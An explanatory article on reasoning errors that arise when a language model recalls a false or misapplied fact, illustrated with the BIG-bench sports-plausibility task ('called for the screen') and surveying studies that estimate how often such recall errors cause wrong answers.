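# Errors from recalled knowledge in language-model reasoning

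## What is a retrieved-knowledge error?

A retrieved-knowledge error is a wrong conclusion that a large language model reaches because it recalled a false or inapplicable fact and relied on it. "Retrieved" here means recalled from the model's own memory, although engineers also use the word for fetching documents from a database. A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Models often answer questions without looking anything up, so their claims about the world have to come from what they learned in training, some of which is wrong or irrelevant to the question.

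### How a model stores and recalls a fact

A language model's parametric knowledge is the knowledge stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions. This knowledge is not stored as readable entries, and it excludes anything supplied by the prompt or a search tool. Researchers measure it with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without consulting documents. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each word's internal representation separately, as the main carriers of factual recall.

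Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, works through an idealised case, the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays". The model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and successive layers add to those numbers. Some directions in the space of these lists correspond to properties, which researchers call features. An attention head, a component that moves information between words, carries the "Michael" feature over to "Jordan". A feed-forward layer combines the two into a feature for Michael Jordan, which activates the stored associations "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Another attention head passes the result to the last word, where the model predicts "basketball".

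The storage step is ordinary matrix multiplication. Let x₁ to xₙ be the strengths of the input features and w₁ to wₙ the corresponding rows of weights. The output is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ. If the Michael Jordan feature is strong and the others are near zero, the output is roughly a scaled copy of Jordan's row, which contains the facts about him. Beckmann concedes that the same sum can also be read as detecting a pattern, so "recall" is partly an interpretation of the arithmetic. On this account, training produces the links between features and facts, and a wrong link works the same way as a right one.

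Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, gave two small open models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". In some layers, they replaced the internal values for Merkel with values from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed those layers. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most could also be retrieved using at least one other set of layers. So nobody can yet determine what a model holds about a given subject by inspecting its internals, and researchers mostly have to find out by prompting it.

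### The reasoning trace

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A user can get one by asking a model to work step by step, whereas a reasoning model has been trained to write long traces by default, often with rewards for correct final answers or for sound individual steps. Some researchers define "reasoning model" more broadly. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, includes any system that uses multiple steps of computation beyond direct generation, even if those steps are hidden. The narrower definition is more useful for studying recall, because a recalled fact is easiest to catch where the model has written it down.

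A false statement in a reasoning trace did not necessarily contribute to the model's answer. Yu and colleagues stress that a displayed rationale is generated text and need not be a transcript of the hidden computation. A trace is faithful if it states the considerations that actually produced the answer, but an unfaithful trace can still read well. Providers may also show users only a summary of the trace, or nothing at all. Finding out whether a false statement led to the answer usually takes an experiment.

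### Two forms of the error

A hallucinated fact is a false statement that the model presents as a fact. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) uses much the same definition in its instructions to a fact-checking model, which must pick out three false statements that were "central to how the LLM arrived at its answer or justified its answer". This wording covers both falsehoods that produced the answer and falsehoods that the LLM added afterwards to defend it, but only the first kind are retrieved-knowledge errors.

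"Hallucination" is a broader term than "retrieved-knowledge error". Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, separates output that contradicts the supplied text from output that conflicts with training data or reality. Suppose an article reports that the American drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a model summarizing it writes that the regulator rejected the vaccine. This is a hallucination by Cossio's definition, but the model misreported text it had been given and may not have drawn on any recalled fact.

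A misapplied fact is a true statement used as if it bore on a case when it does not. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a prompt in which a model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions but "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The model may still answer Einstein because he is so strongly associated with relativity. Einstein did formulate the theory, so someone who checked each sentence of the model's reasoning against an encyclopedia might find nothing to correct. The error is the unstated assumption that this fact decides the question.

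The definition also requires that the conclusion be wrong and that the model relied on the fact. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied texts, reports that 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step (here, a step that departs from the supplied text) still end in the correct answer. Sometimes the model substitutes something memorised for what the text provides, and the memorised content happens to agree with the expected answer. This is bad practice, but it isn't a retrieved-knowledge error because the conclusion is correct. A false statement that the model retracts before anything depends on it doesn't count either, because the model didn't rely on it.

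### One question, four wrong traces

The correct answer to the question "Is the sentence 'the basketball player called for the screen' plausible?" is yes. In basketball, a screen is a legal block in which a player stands in a defender's way to free a teammate, and the player with the ball often asks for one. In American football, a screen pass is a short throw to a receiver with blockers in front of him. The four constructed traces below all end in the same wrong answer.

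| What goes wrong | The trace | Retrieved-knowledge error? |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not know the term | "I do not know what a screen is in basketball. The phrase sounds odd. Implausible." | No |
| It states something false | "In basketball every screen is a foul. No player would ask a teammate to commit a foul. Implausible." | Yes, a hallucinated fact |
| It recalls the wrong sport | "In American football a screen is a short pass to a receiver behind blockers. Basketball has no such play. Implausible." | Yes, a misapplied fact |
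| It draws a bad inference | "In basketball a screen is a legal block that frees a teammate. The teammate sets it, so the player with the ball cannot call for it. Implausible." | No |

The trace that admits ignorance may reflect a knowledge gap, a fact that the model cannot produce even when asked for it directly. The model recalled no fact in that trace, so its mistake was to give a verdict anyway. The foul trace may also reflect a gap, if the model lacked a definition and made one up. But if the same model defines a screen correctly when asked about it separately, the false statement is a context-sensitive factual error, which *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from a knowledge gap. The trace reads the same either way, and it counts as a retrieved-knowledge error in both cases because the conclusion rests on the false statement.

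Everything in the football trace is true, including the remark that basketball has no such play, but the trace includes no check on which sport's screen the sentence is about. The trace with the bad inference has the right sport and the right definition, but it draws an invalid inference from who sets the screen to who may ask for it. A glossary of basketball terms would probably fix the error in the foul trace. It would not fix the bad inference, because that trace already contains the definition.

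### Errors that belong elsewhere

If the prompt had contained a faulty glossary that defined a screen as a foul, and the model had relied on it, the answer would have been just as wrong, but the false premise would have come from the document. Such errors belong to the study of search tools and source quality. A retrieved-knowledge error does occur when the model replaces a correct statement in the document with a memorised fact and gets the answer wrong as a result.

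A model can also misread its prompt. Yu and colleagues cite work on graph colouring, in which the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. In some traces, the model adds connections that aren't in the prompt and then reasons coherently about the wrong network. Its false premise is a misreading of the prompt and does not come from stored knowledge about the world.

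Plain slips of calculation and logic are further from being retrieved-knowledge errors. In one trace that Yu and colleagues analyse, the model gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29, when it is 1, and carries that and three more wrong remainders into later products. Correcting the final number would leave the faulty working intact, but the mistake doesn't involve an outside fact about the world. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark for logical reasoning, includes a more borderline example. Told that John is a driver, a model applies a rule about the licensing of doctors and concludes that John must have a medical licence. This is a slip of logic if the rule is one of the given premises, but it would be a misapplied fact if the model had recalled the rule from memory.

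### The borderline case: true in general, wrong here

The difficult cases are facts that hold in general but fail under the conditions of the question. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Korean benchmarks, includes an exam question about how to keep a large sum in bank deposits fully protected. The answer is to divide it among several institutions, because deposits are protected only up to a limit at each one. A trace might recall that "bank deposits are protected" and recommend a single bank. A lenient reader would call the recalled statement true but misapplied, while a strict reader would call it false because it leaves out the limit. A third reader might say that the model knew the rule but reasoned badly about its scope.

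The most workable convention is to classify the error by the sentence as written. "Bank deposits are protected" is then a misapplied fact, while "the whole of this deposit is protected" is a hallucinated one if the model presents it as recalled. A slightly different wording of the same trace would, however, change the classification.

Errors that are hard to classify as failures of knowledge or failures of application are common enough to affect any count. Kim and colleagues collected 5,808 wrong answers from three Korean models and had another model, GPT-5.4, assign each a main cause. It attributed 2,425 to recalling a specific fact or value incorrectly, and 1,401 to stating the correct rule but misjudging its scope, a condition or an exception. The study classifies the second group as failures of application rather than knowledge. Kim and colleagues then gave two of the models the correct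 knowledge for a subset of 702 questions and asked again. The models corrected 91.0% and 84.7% of the wrong recalls, but also 75.9% and 78.9% of the misjudged rules. Many of the misjudged rules may therefore have involved missing knowledge, such as the exception itself, or the supplied facts may simply have drawn attention to the rule that mattered.

### Many names for one error

Researchers have no agreed name for these errors, which makes the literature hard to search. The broadest survey of the area, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), classifies failures by type of reasoning and type of failure. The types of reasoning are informal judgement, formal logic, and reasoning about the physical world. The types of failure are those fundamental to how the models are built, those confined to some application, and instability under small changes of wording.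 The survey doesn't classify failures by where a wrong premise came from, so recall errors appear throughout its categories.

Some retrieved-knowledge errors appear under "inhibitory control", the capacity to suppress a habitual response when the context has changed. Others appear under cognitive biases, which include confirmation bias and the "content effect", a tendency to do worse on abstract or unfamiliar material. The coding failures include a particularly clear example of a misapplied fact. When a prompt swaps two of Python's built-in functions, models continue with the usual code, which would be correct without the swap. The "reversal curse" appears under formal logic, although it looks much like a knowledge gap. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who her son was, it replied that it did not have the information. In one of the physics failures, ChatGPT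 falsely asserted that no net force acts on a teddy bear thrown into the air when it reaches the top of its flight, but still gave the correct acceleration.

Song and colleagues' survey puts hallucination in an appendix, under failures that are not failures of reasoning. This fits poorly with the survey's own definition, which counts a response that departs significantly from factual correctness as a reasoning failure. The foul trace could be classified either way. A retrieved-knowledge error involves both knowledge and reasoning, so it doesn't fit a sharp division between the two, though that division is a natural one to draw.

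Other papers classify these errors differently. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) notes that there is no single accepted taxonomy and reports that "incorrect knowledge" often covers both wrong recall and correct recall that ignores the context, which is close to the pair of forms defined above. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "logic-based hallucinations" for cases where the content may be accurate but the inference or the grasp of context is wrong. Both the football trace and the bad inference would qualify. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) uses the broadest label, "factual errors", which covers false recall, misapplied formulas, bad arithmetic and invalid logical steps. A rate of "factual errors" in that sense would include the slip over 1024 and 33, so it can't be compared directly with another study's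 rate of false recall.

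## How does a model confuse one sport with another?

The question about the basketball player who called for the screen follows the format of "sports understanding", a task in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Each item is a short sentence about an athlete, and the model must judge whether it is plausible. "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible because Murray plays basketball, where "the line" is the free-throw line. "Sam Darnold passed the puck" is implausible because Darnold plays American football and pucks are used in hockey. The model is given only the sentence, so it has to answer from parametric knowledge.

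### Two lookups and a comparison

In the usual solution, the model recalls the athlete's sport, recalls the sport that the action belongs to, and compares the two. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) state in *Text and Patterns* that the answer is yes if and only if the two sports are the same.

Under this rule, a wrong recall is more likely to change the answer when the sentence is plausible. If the two sports match, one wrong recall produces a mismatch and a wrong "no". If they differ, a wrong recall changes the answer only when the recalled sport is the same as the other one. For example, a trace that places Darnold's puck in lacrosse contains a false statement but still reaches the right answer.

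The first lookup is usually easier, since most full names match only one famous athlete. The second depends on short phrases, and different sports use some of the same words.

### Words that several sports share

The comparison rule assumes that each action belongs to one sport. But "screen" is used in basketball, American football and hockey, where players screen a goalkeeper by standing in the way of the shot. Soccer, hockey, rugby and American football also all have offside rules, which differ between the sports.

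A sentence that pairs an athlete with an action is plausible if the action occurs in the athlete's sport, even if it also occurs in others. A model that recalls only one sport for the action will reject sensible sentences. For example, given "the hockey player was offside", a model might recall that offside is a rule in soccer and judge the sentence implausible. The recalled fact is true but misapplied, because hockey also has an offside rule. The model may recall soccer first because the training text mentioned it most often with the word "offside".

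The word "football" can cause the opposite mistake. *SportQA* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence in which Tom Brady, an American football player, throws a touchdown in the Champions League Final, a soccer match. A model could recall that Brady plays football and that the Champions League is a football competition, and then accept the sentence. Each recalled statement is true in some variety of English, but "football" means American football in the first and soccer in the second. The example traces that Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh gave their models avoid this ambiguity by using the full term "American football".

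### What writing out the lookups changed

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's experiments are dated, since their main model was PaLM-62B, a 62-billion-weight Google model from 2022, but they are still useful because they varied one part of the prompt at a time. Every prompt began with a few solved examples. When each example had only a question and an answer, PaLM-62B got 71.08% of the sentences right. When the examples also contained a short trace with both lookups, the model wrote such traces itself and its accuracy rose to 93.67%. The accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, rose from 70.2% to 98.3%.

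The examples included only a handful of athletes, so they could not have supplied the facts for hundreds of other sentences. PaLM-62B must have already learned many of those facts but failed to use them when it answered immediately.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh then altered the example traces. The table gives PaLM-62B's accuracy with each version.

| Trace in the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both lookups, with real athletes and actions | 93.67% |
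| The word ACTIVITY in place of the action | 92.11% |
| The word PERSON in place of the athlete's name | 85.90% |
| The action's sport first, then the athlete's | 83.47% |
| Invented names and activities | 79.72% |
| Only a remark that both belong to the same sport | 74.13% |
| No trace | 71.08% |
| The word SPORT in place of the sport | 64.59% |
| A false sport for both athlete and action | 46.02% |

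Removing the action or the athlete's name from the examples had a limited effect on accuracy because the model could copy both from the question. The sport is not in the question, so the model has to recall it. When the examples had a placeholder instead of the sport, the model wrote placeholders in its own traces too. Given a sentence in which the basketball player Norman Powell commits a blocking foul, it wrote that Powell plays "SPORT1" and that the foul is part of "SPORT2", and answered no. The trace had the right form but contained no recalled fact, and accuracy was lower than when the model answered without a trace.

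The invented examples kept the sentence pattern and named real sports, but paired them with made-up people and activities, such as Adair Foster, a basketball player who juggles paper cups. Accuracy was about 14 points lower than with the ordinary trace, but still above the 71.08% with no trace. These examples may plausibly have taught the model the form of the answer without prompting it to recall anything true, since no one could know Foster's sport, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

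The drop of about ten points when the order changed is harder to explain. When the athlete comes first, the model has already written down a sport by the time it reaches the action. Having written "basketball" could help it place an ambiguous phrase like "called for the screen". The sport it wrote down could also mislead it when the action comes from a different sport.

### Ten wrong answers

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh print ten sentences that PaLM-62B judged wrongly with the ordinary trace prompt and differently with the prompt containing false sports. They chose the sentences for that disagreement, so these are not a random sample of the model's errors. With the ordinary prompt, the model accepted all ten sentences, which are marked implausible in the answer key, and in each trace it assigned the action to the athlete's own sport.

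The format explains part of this, since a trace that ends in "yes" has to name the same sport twice. Which lookup failed is more informative. In four of the ten, the model matched the athlete to the right sport but stated something false about the action. It assigned a double stepover, a soccer feint, to basketball, and a screen pass to hockey. It wrote that scoring in the third period is part of soccer, which has two halves. For the sentence "Deandre Ayton hit the back shoulder fade in the Superbowl", it assigned the fade to basketball, where a fadeaway is a kind of shot, and did not mention the Super Bowl in its trace. These are retrieved-knowledge errors with hallucinated facts.

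In a fifth case, the hockey player Mathew Barzal "called for the screen" and the model assigned the action to hockey. Hockey has screens, so this false "yes" is less clearly wrong than the other four.

The remaining five seem to reflect problems with the answer key more than with the model. Three are about basketball players who "ran out of bounds". The model accepted these sentences, which are plausible in basketball, but the key treats running out of bounds as an action from another sport. The key also rejects "Kyle Tucker launched a triple", although Tucker plays baseball and a triple is a baseball hit. In "Pedro struck out the side", the model assumed Pedro was a baseball player, while the key presumably means a soccer player of the same name. The people who built the task seem to have made the same simplification as the model by giving each phrase a single sport, so a model would have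 to give some wrong answers to score 100%.

### When the prompt itself contains wrong facts

In the last row of the table, the examples contained falsehoods, for instance that Jamal Murray plays soccer and that being perfect from the line is part of soccer, and accuracy fell to 46.02%. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that a score below 50% may mean the model was actively producing wrong answers. Their appendix weakens this reading, because accuracy across three orderings of the examples was 43.54%, 49.12% and 52.84%, an average of 48.50%, which is close to chance.

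False examples did much less harm on mathematical word problems, where wrong equations in the examples lowered the same model's accuracy only from 27.37% to 24.39%. A model can copy the layout of a calculation from a bad example and still do its own arithmetic. The sports task depends almost entirely on recall, which the bad examples demonstrated wrongly.

One output from this condition looks like a clear confusion of two sports. For the sentence about Barzal, the model first called him a basketball player and then wrote, "Calling for the screen is part of American football, not basketball." This output and the others like it followed prompts that contained wrong facts, so they can't show how often the model would make the mistake without those facts. With the ordinary examples, the model had assigned calling for the screen to hockey.

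The answer after the two false statements was "no", which matches the answer key. Barzal plays neither sport, but the two mistakes happened to produce a mismatch. Because the conclusion is right, this is not a retrieved-knowledge error. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh mark the statement about the screen as true, another sign that the word easily misleads people too. A prompt that suggests an answer can also change a model's judgment of these sentences, even if it contains no false fact about sport.

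### Each lookup as a named step

An ordinary trace is free text, so someone has to read it to find the faulty step. Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, gave the steps names. In their method, Program Trace Prompting, the examples look like the printed record of a computer program. One line calls a step named `sport_for` with the athlete's name as its input, and the next gives the sport it returned. A second call does the same for the action. A step named `consistent_sports` then compares the two results and returns true or false. No such program exists, because the prompt describes each step without giving any code for it. The language model writes the whole record, including the recalled sports.

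Cohen and Cohen illustrate the possible mistakes with a sentence in which the soccer player Santi Cazorla scores a touchdown. In the correct record, `sport_for` returns soccer for Cazorla and "NFL football and rugby" for the touchdown, and the comparison returns false. They distinguish two ways for this to go wrong:

- A local error is a wrong output from a particular step. If `sport_for` returns rugby for Cazorla, the comparison correctly finds a match and the final answer is wrong.
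- A non-local error is a fault in how the steps fit together. `sport_for` might correctly return soccer, but the model then copies "rugby" into the comparison.

A retrieved-knowledge error in this task would normally be a local error in `sport_for`. In other tasks, a local error may instead be an arithmetic mistake.

Naming the steps did not lower accuracy on sports understanding. A 2024 Claude Sonnet model scored 97.4% on 190 unseen sentences both with named steps and with an ordinary trace, which is five errors each. To locate errors, Cohen and Cohen read every wrong trace in a separate set of 30 examples from each of 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of BIG-bench tasks on which earlier models had done poorly. Of the wrong traces, 77.8% contained a local error and 22.2% a non-local one. More than 80% of the non-local errors came from three tasks, which involved matching brackets,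 recognising shapes and judging formal arguments. None came from sports understanding. This fits the idea that recall is the weak point in that task, but the evidence is thin, because 97.4% accuracy implies only about one wrong trace among 30 sports sentences.

Cohen and Cohen also tested whether the steps are modular, meaning that a step's output depends only on its stated inputs. If `sport_for` is modular, its answer for "called for the screen" doesn't depend on which athlete the model has just looked up. To test a step, they ran it alone in a fresh prompt, put that output into the original record, and let the model continue from there. They compared accuracy, the number of steps and the sequence of steps with those of the unaltered records. Neither sports step showed a significant change. This is weak evidence of modularity, since a larger sample might reveal a difference.

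A second experiment shows that a step can use information outside its listed inputs. Cohen and Cohen removed the athlete's sport from the inputs of `consistent_sports`, leaving one input and nothing to compare it with. Accuracy was 98.4%, because the model could still read the missing sport a few lines higher up. When they forced the step to use only its remaining input, its output matched the earlier output only 56.8% of the time. Final accuracy was still 97.4%. The model often added another comparison to the record and corrected itself.

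Modularity has a drawback when sports share vocabulary, because a lookup that receives only the phrase "called for the screen" can't use the athlete to choose a meaning. But including the athlete may bias the lookup towards that athlete's sport, as in PaLM-62B's wrong answers. Returning every sport that has such an action avoids both problems. The touchdown example partly does this by returning two sports, and Cohen and Cohen note that `sport_for` could reasonably return a list. The comparison would then check whether the athlete's sport is on the list.

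### Harder sports questions

Models have scored 97% and 98% on the plausibility task, so it no longer separates good models from better ones, especially if some of its answers are wrong. Xia and colleagues add that matching names to activities is a shallow test of sports understanding. Their replacement, SportQA, has 70,592 multiple-choice questions at three levels: historical facts, rules and tactics, and match situations written by experienced student-athletes. BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a 2025 successor to BIG-Bench Hard, uses SportQA questions in place of the plausibility sentences.

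The published SportQA results are also dated, since the strongest model tested was GPT-4. With five worked examples, it scored 85.63% on facts and 78.82% on rules and tactics. On the easier match situations, which had a single question, it scored 73.58%, against 96.63% for student-athletes who specialised in the sport. On the hardest situations, which had sub-questions, it scored 23.01% against their 91.84%. A question there can have up to four correct options, and getting one sub-question wrong makes the whole answer wrong. The athletes were scored the same way, so strict scoring can't explain the gap between them and GPT-4.

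Xia and colleagues also examined 20 wrong answers from each level. Two of their categories for the lower levels overlap with retrieved-knowledge errors. "Incorrect fact recall" covers facts that are wrong or "not applicable to the given context", so it combines hallucinated and misapplied facts. "Misuse of known information" includes applying a general rule to a situation where it gives the wrong result. A third category, poor grasp of the concept itself, was the largest at these levels, with 40% of the errors. The samples were small, and GPT-4 explained its answers after choosing them, so its explanations may not reflect how it chose them.

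SportQA is harder than the task it replaced, but it is no harder a test of whether a model confuses one sport with another. Many of its questions name the sport, and the worked examples for the second level come from the same sport as the question, so the model seldom has to decide which sport a word belongs to. SportQA also groups rugby with American football, so its scores by sport can't show whether a model confuses the two.

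The newest of these tests, *BasketTactics* (Jing, Gao and colleagues, November 2026), contains 39,954 questions about video of 1,968 basketball possessions. For some questions, the video stops early and the model must predict what happens next. For others, it reviews the whole possession. Without extra training, the best of ten models chose the correct next action 52.28% of the time, but it got the action, its result and the players involved all right only 26.79% of the time. The ten included GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, but not the stronger GPT-6 Astra, which was used to help draft the questions.

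Low scores here mostly reflect trouble with the video. When Jing and colleagues added a written record of who did what and where, GPT-5.6-Luna's score for reviewing the attack rose from 11.41 to 17.99 out of 20. The record made the review easier by including the results of the actions, but it didn't explain the tactics, so the model must have known enough about basketball to supply much of that explanation itself.

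Jing and colleagues sorted 1,170 responses by their main error, using five categories:

- misperceiving something in the video
- describing something that is not in it
- misunderstanding the question, or misapplying basketball rules, concepts or terms
- drawing a wrong inference from the right facts
- leaving out key evidence

Other problems were more common than misapplied rules and terms. Missing evidence was the largest category in the predictions of four of the six model versions examined, and misperception was the largest in the reviews of all six. Misapplied rules and terms share a third category with misread questions, so the size of that category doesn't show how often models misapply facts. Each response also has only one label, so a misapplied term isn't counted if the answer contains a worse error.

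One draft answer to a BasketTactics question used the word "screen" wrongly even though the sport was never in doubt. It described the player with the ball driving to the basket off a screen. An expert reviewer changed this to a drive without a screen, because the nearby teammate had not blocked or delayed the defender. The error may be a misapplied term, if the model treated any nearby teammate as a screen. It may equally be a misperception, if the model used the correct definition but wrongly detected a block.

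## How often does a wrong answer start from a wrong fact?

Published estimates range from about 6% to nearly 70% of wrong answers. The low figure comes from legal questions whose prompts already contained the rules, and the high one from mathematics problems, where the "facts" include arithmetic steps. Neither figure is strictly a rate of errors from recalled knowledge.

### Asking the same question in isolation

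The high figure comes from *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, in which Hu and colleagues tested whether a model already knew what it had stated wrongly. They took 2,500 problems from a mathematics collection called BOBA and gave them to two small open models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which have about four billion weights each. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, acted as judge. The procedure has four steps:

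1. The small model writes a reasoning trace and an answer.
2. The judge compares the answer with the standard solution and sets the correct ones aside.
3. In each remaining trace, the judge finds the earliest sentence that sends the later reasoning off course. If the sentence contradicts the problem or an earlier step, it is a context conflict. If it is false in itself, it is a factual error.
4. The judge rewrites each factual error as a self-contained question, which the small model answers in a fresh prompt. A wrong answer indicates a knowledge gap, and a right one a context-sensitive factual error.

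For example, a trace might state that if a + b = 5 and ab = 6, then a² + b² = 11. The new question gives the same two conditions and asks for a² + b². The correct answer is 13.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 66.32% of the problems. Of its wrong answers, 68% came from context-sensitive factual errors, 21% from context conflicts and 11% from knowledge gaps. The Thinking model was more accurate and had very few knowledge gaps, but context-sensitive errors again made up nearly 70% of its failures.

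The result depends somewhat on the judge. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to judge the Instruct model's traces, the context-sensitive share fell to 59%, mainly because this judge found more context conflicts. The results differed less for factual errors alone. The small model answered 86% of the rewritten questions correctly under the first judge and 83% under the second.

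### What the test counts as a fact

The judge's instructions define a factual error as a checkable mistake in arithmetic, algebra or the use of a theorem. Their examples include 7 × 8 = 54 and (a + b)² = a² + b². A model might have recalled either one wrongly, since it can memorise multiplication tables and identities. But the category also includes calculation slips. In one of the study's examples, a model correctly lists the divisors of 220 that are smaller than 220, then adds them up to 304 instead of 284. The three published categories don't separate such slips from false recall, so nobody can calculate a rate of recall errors from the 70%.

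*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) would classify many of these errors differently. It reserves "factual hallucination" for missing knowledge and uses "procedural hallucination" for failing to carry out a task that the prompt fully specifies. In its example, a model counting the r's in "strawberry" listed the letters and kept a running count, but its final answer changed to 6 and then 8 as the trace grew longer. The correct count was usually still recoverable from the model's internal values.

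### A right answer on the second try

Hu and colleagues conclude that the model had the knowledge but erred because of the surrounding trace. However, random slips alone could produce a success rate close to the 86% seen on the rewritten questions. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of multiplication wrong 10% of the time at random, whatever text comes before it. The test retries only the failures, and the model would get 90% of them right on the second attempt. Those would all count as context-sensitive errors, even though the context had no effect.

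A model's answers can vary widely between attempts at the same task. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at one question, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), Normand, Borsi and colleagues had a model review the same patients' records ten times. Its output was highly consistent for only 14.2% of patients.

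A better control, which Hu and colleagues did not run, would re-ask the question within the original context. Researchers would cut the trace just before the faulty sentence, let the model continue from there many times, and ask the isolated question equally often. If the model made the mistake in 40% of the continuations but only 5% of the isolated answers, the context would clearly matter. If the two rates were equal, chance would be enough to explain the result.

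They tested the effect of context indirectly, by adding irrelevant conditions to problems from other collections. The Instruct model's accuracy fell from 89.69% to 75.13% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and by 7 to 8 points on two harder sets. So irrelevant text can disrupt these small models. But another model wrote the additions and was instructed to make them misleading, so a model's own trace may be less disruptive. The isolated question may also be easier because it specifies exactly what to work out and lets the model spend a whole answer on that one step.

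### A similar test with larger models

Hu, Tong and colleagues ran a comparable test on larger models with 2,925 questions like the one about Fermi and Einstein, in which a fact rules out one of two scientists. For each question, the models also answered two separate ones about that fact, one for each scientist. The table shows the results with each model's reasoning set low or off.

| Model | Questions with both facts right when asked separately | Error rate on those questions | Error rate on the rest | Share of all errors made with both facts right |
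|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.13% | 2.01% | 19.05% | 78.08% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.54% | 7.91% | 34.52% | 57.56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.34% | 18.99% | 39.74% | 60.66% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.52% | 34.46% | 41.30% | 55.10% |

Across these and the higher reasoning settings, the models had both facts right in 36% to 80% of their errors, and both wrong in at most 5.5%. Gemini's share in the last column is the highest mostly because it got both facts right on nearly every question, so almost any error would fall in that group. The two error rates are more informative. Gemini was about nine times as likely to choose the wrong scientist when it got at least one of the separate questions wrong. Missing knowledge greatly raised the risk of error, but it was uncommon, so it accounted for a minority of the errors in most settings.

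As a control, Hu, Tong and colleagues also put both scientists' full profiles in the prompt. The error rate was then zero in six of the eight model settings and at most 3.38% in the others. The models could therefore compare two people well enough, and the difficulty came from having to recall the decisive fact while choosing. Some of the correct answers to the separate questions may still have been lucky guesses. The researchers also caution that they built the questions to provoke this kind of failure, so the figures don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

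### Stored but not recalled

A model that fails the isolated question may still have the fact in its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot recall.

They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. For each fact, they tested 13 models with several questions and collected eight answers to each. The grade of a question q is the share of correct answers among those that a grading model could mark right or wrong:

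g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model counts as having encoded a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks. Both show it the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the missing detail. A model counts as knowing a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four questions asked without the passage. Two ask for the detail that comes later in the source (where did Oasis first play?), and two ask in reverse (who first played at the Boardwalk?). The 0.5 threshold requires a majority of correct answers, so a single lucky answer can't decide the outcome.

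The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% without a reasoning trace and 11–12% with one. The prompts asked for only the answer, and fewer than 5% of replies were partial, unverifiable or missing. So a model that couldn't recall a fact usually stated something false.

Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since a model has to pass only one generous test to count as having encoded a fact, but four strict ones to count as knowing it. A model that can say where Oasis first played, but not who first played at the Boardwalk, doesn't count as knowing the fact, even though this wouldn't cause an error in a trace that needed only where Oasis first played. But the definitions can't explain why recall was so much worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited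 fifth of pages, and it recalled 84.6% of those. For the least visited fifth, it had encoded 94.5% of the facts and recalled 63.3% of those.

Smaller models more often lack the fact altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the model with one billion weights to 23% in the largest, with 27 billion. The Qwen models, with four billion weights, would therefore probably have shown far more knowledge gaps on Wikipedia facts than they did on mathematics.

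### Labelling the premises of legal arguments

In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) examined every premise in a trace, not only the one where the reasoning went wrong. They used multiple-choice questions from a textbook on American civil procedure. Human annotators read the 537 premises in the traces that four models wrote for 30 of these questions. They labelled a premise misinterpreted if the model misread or misapplied a rule or the facts of the case, hallucinated if it contradicted the given facts or had no basis in reality, and irrelevant if the argument didn't need it. The shares in the table are calculated from the published counts. They don't always add up to 100%, partly because a premise could have more than one label.

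| Model | Correct | Misinterpreted | Hallucinated | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69.6% | 23.0% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.6% | 20.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.6% | 27.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 81.1% | 16.9% | 0% | 1.4% |

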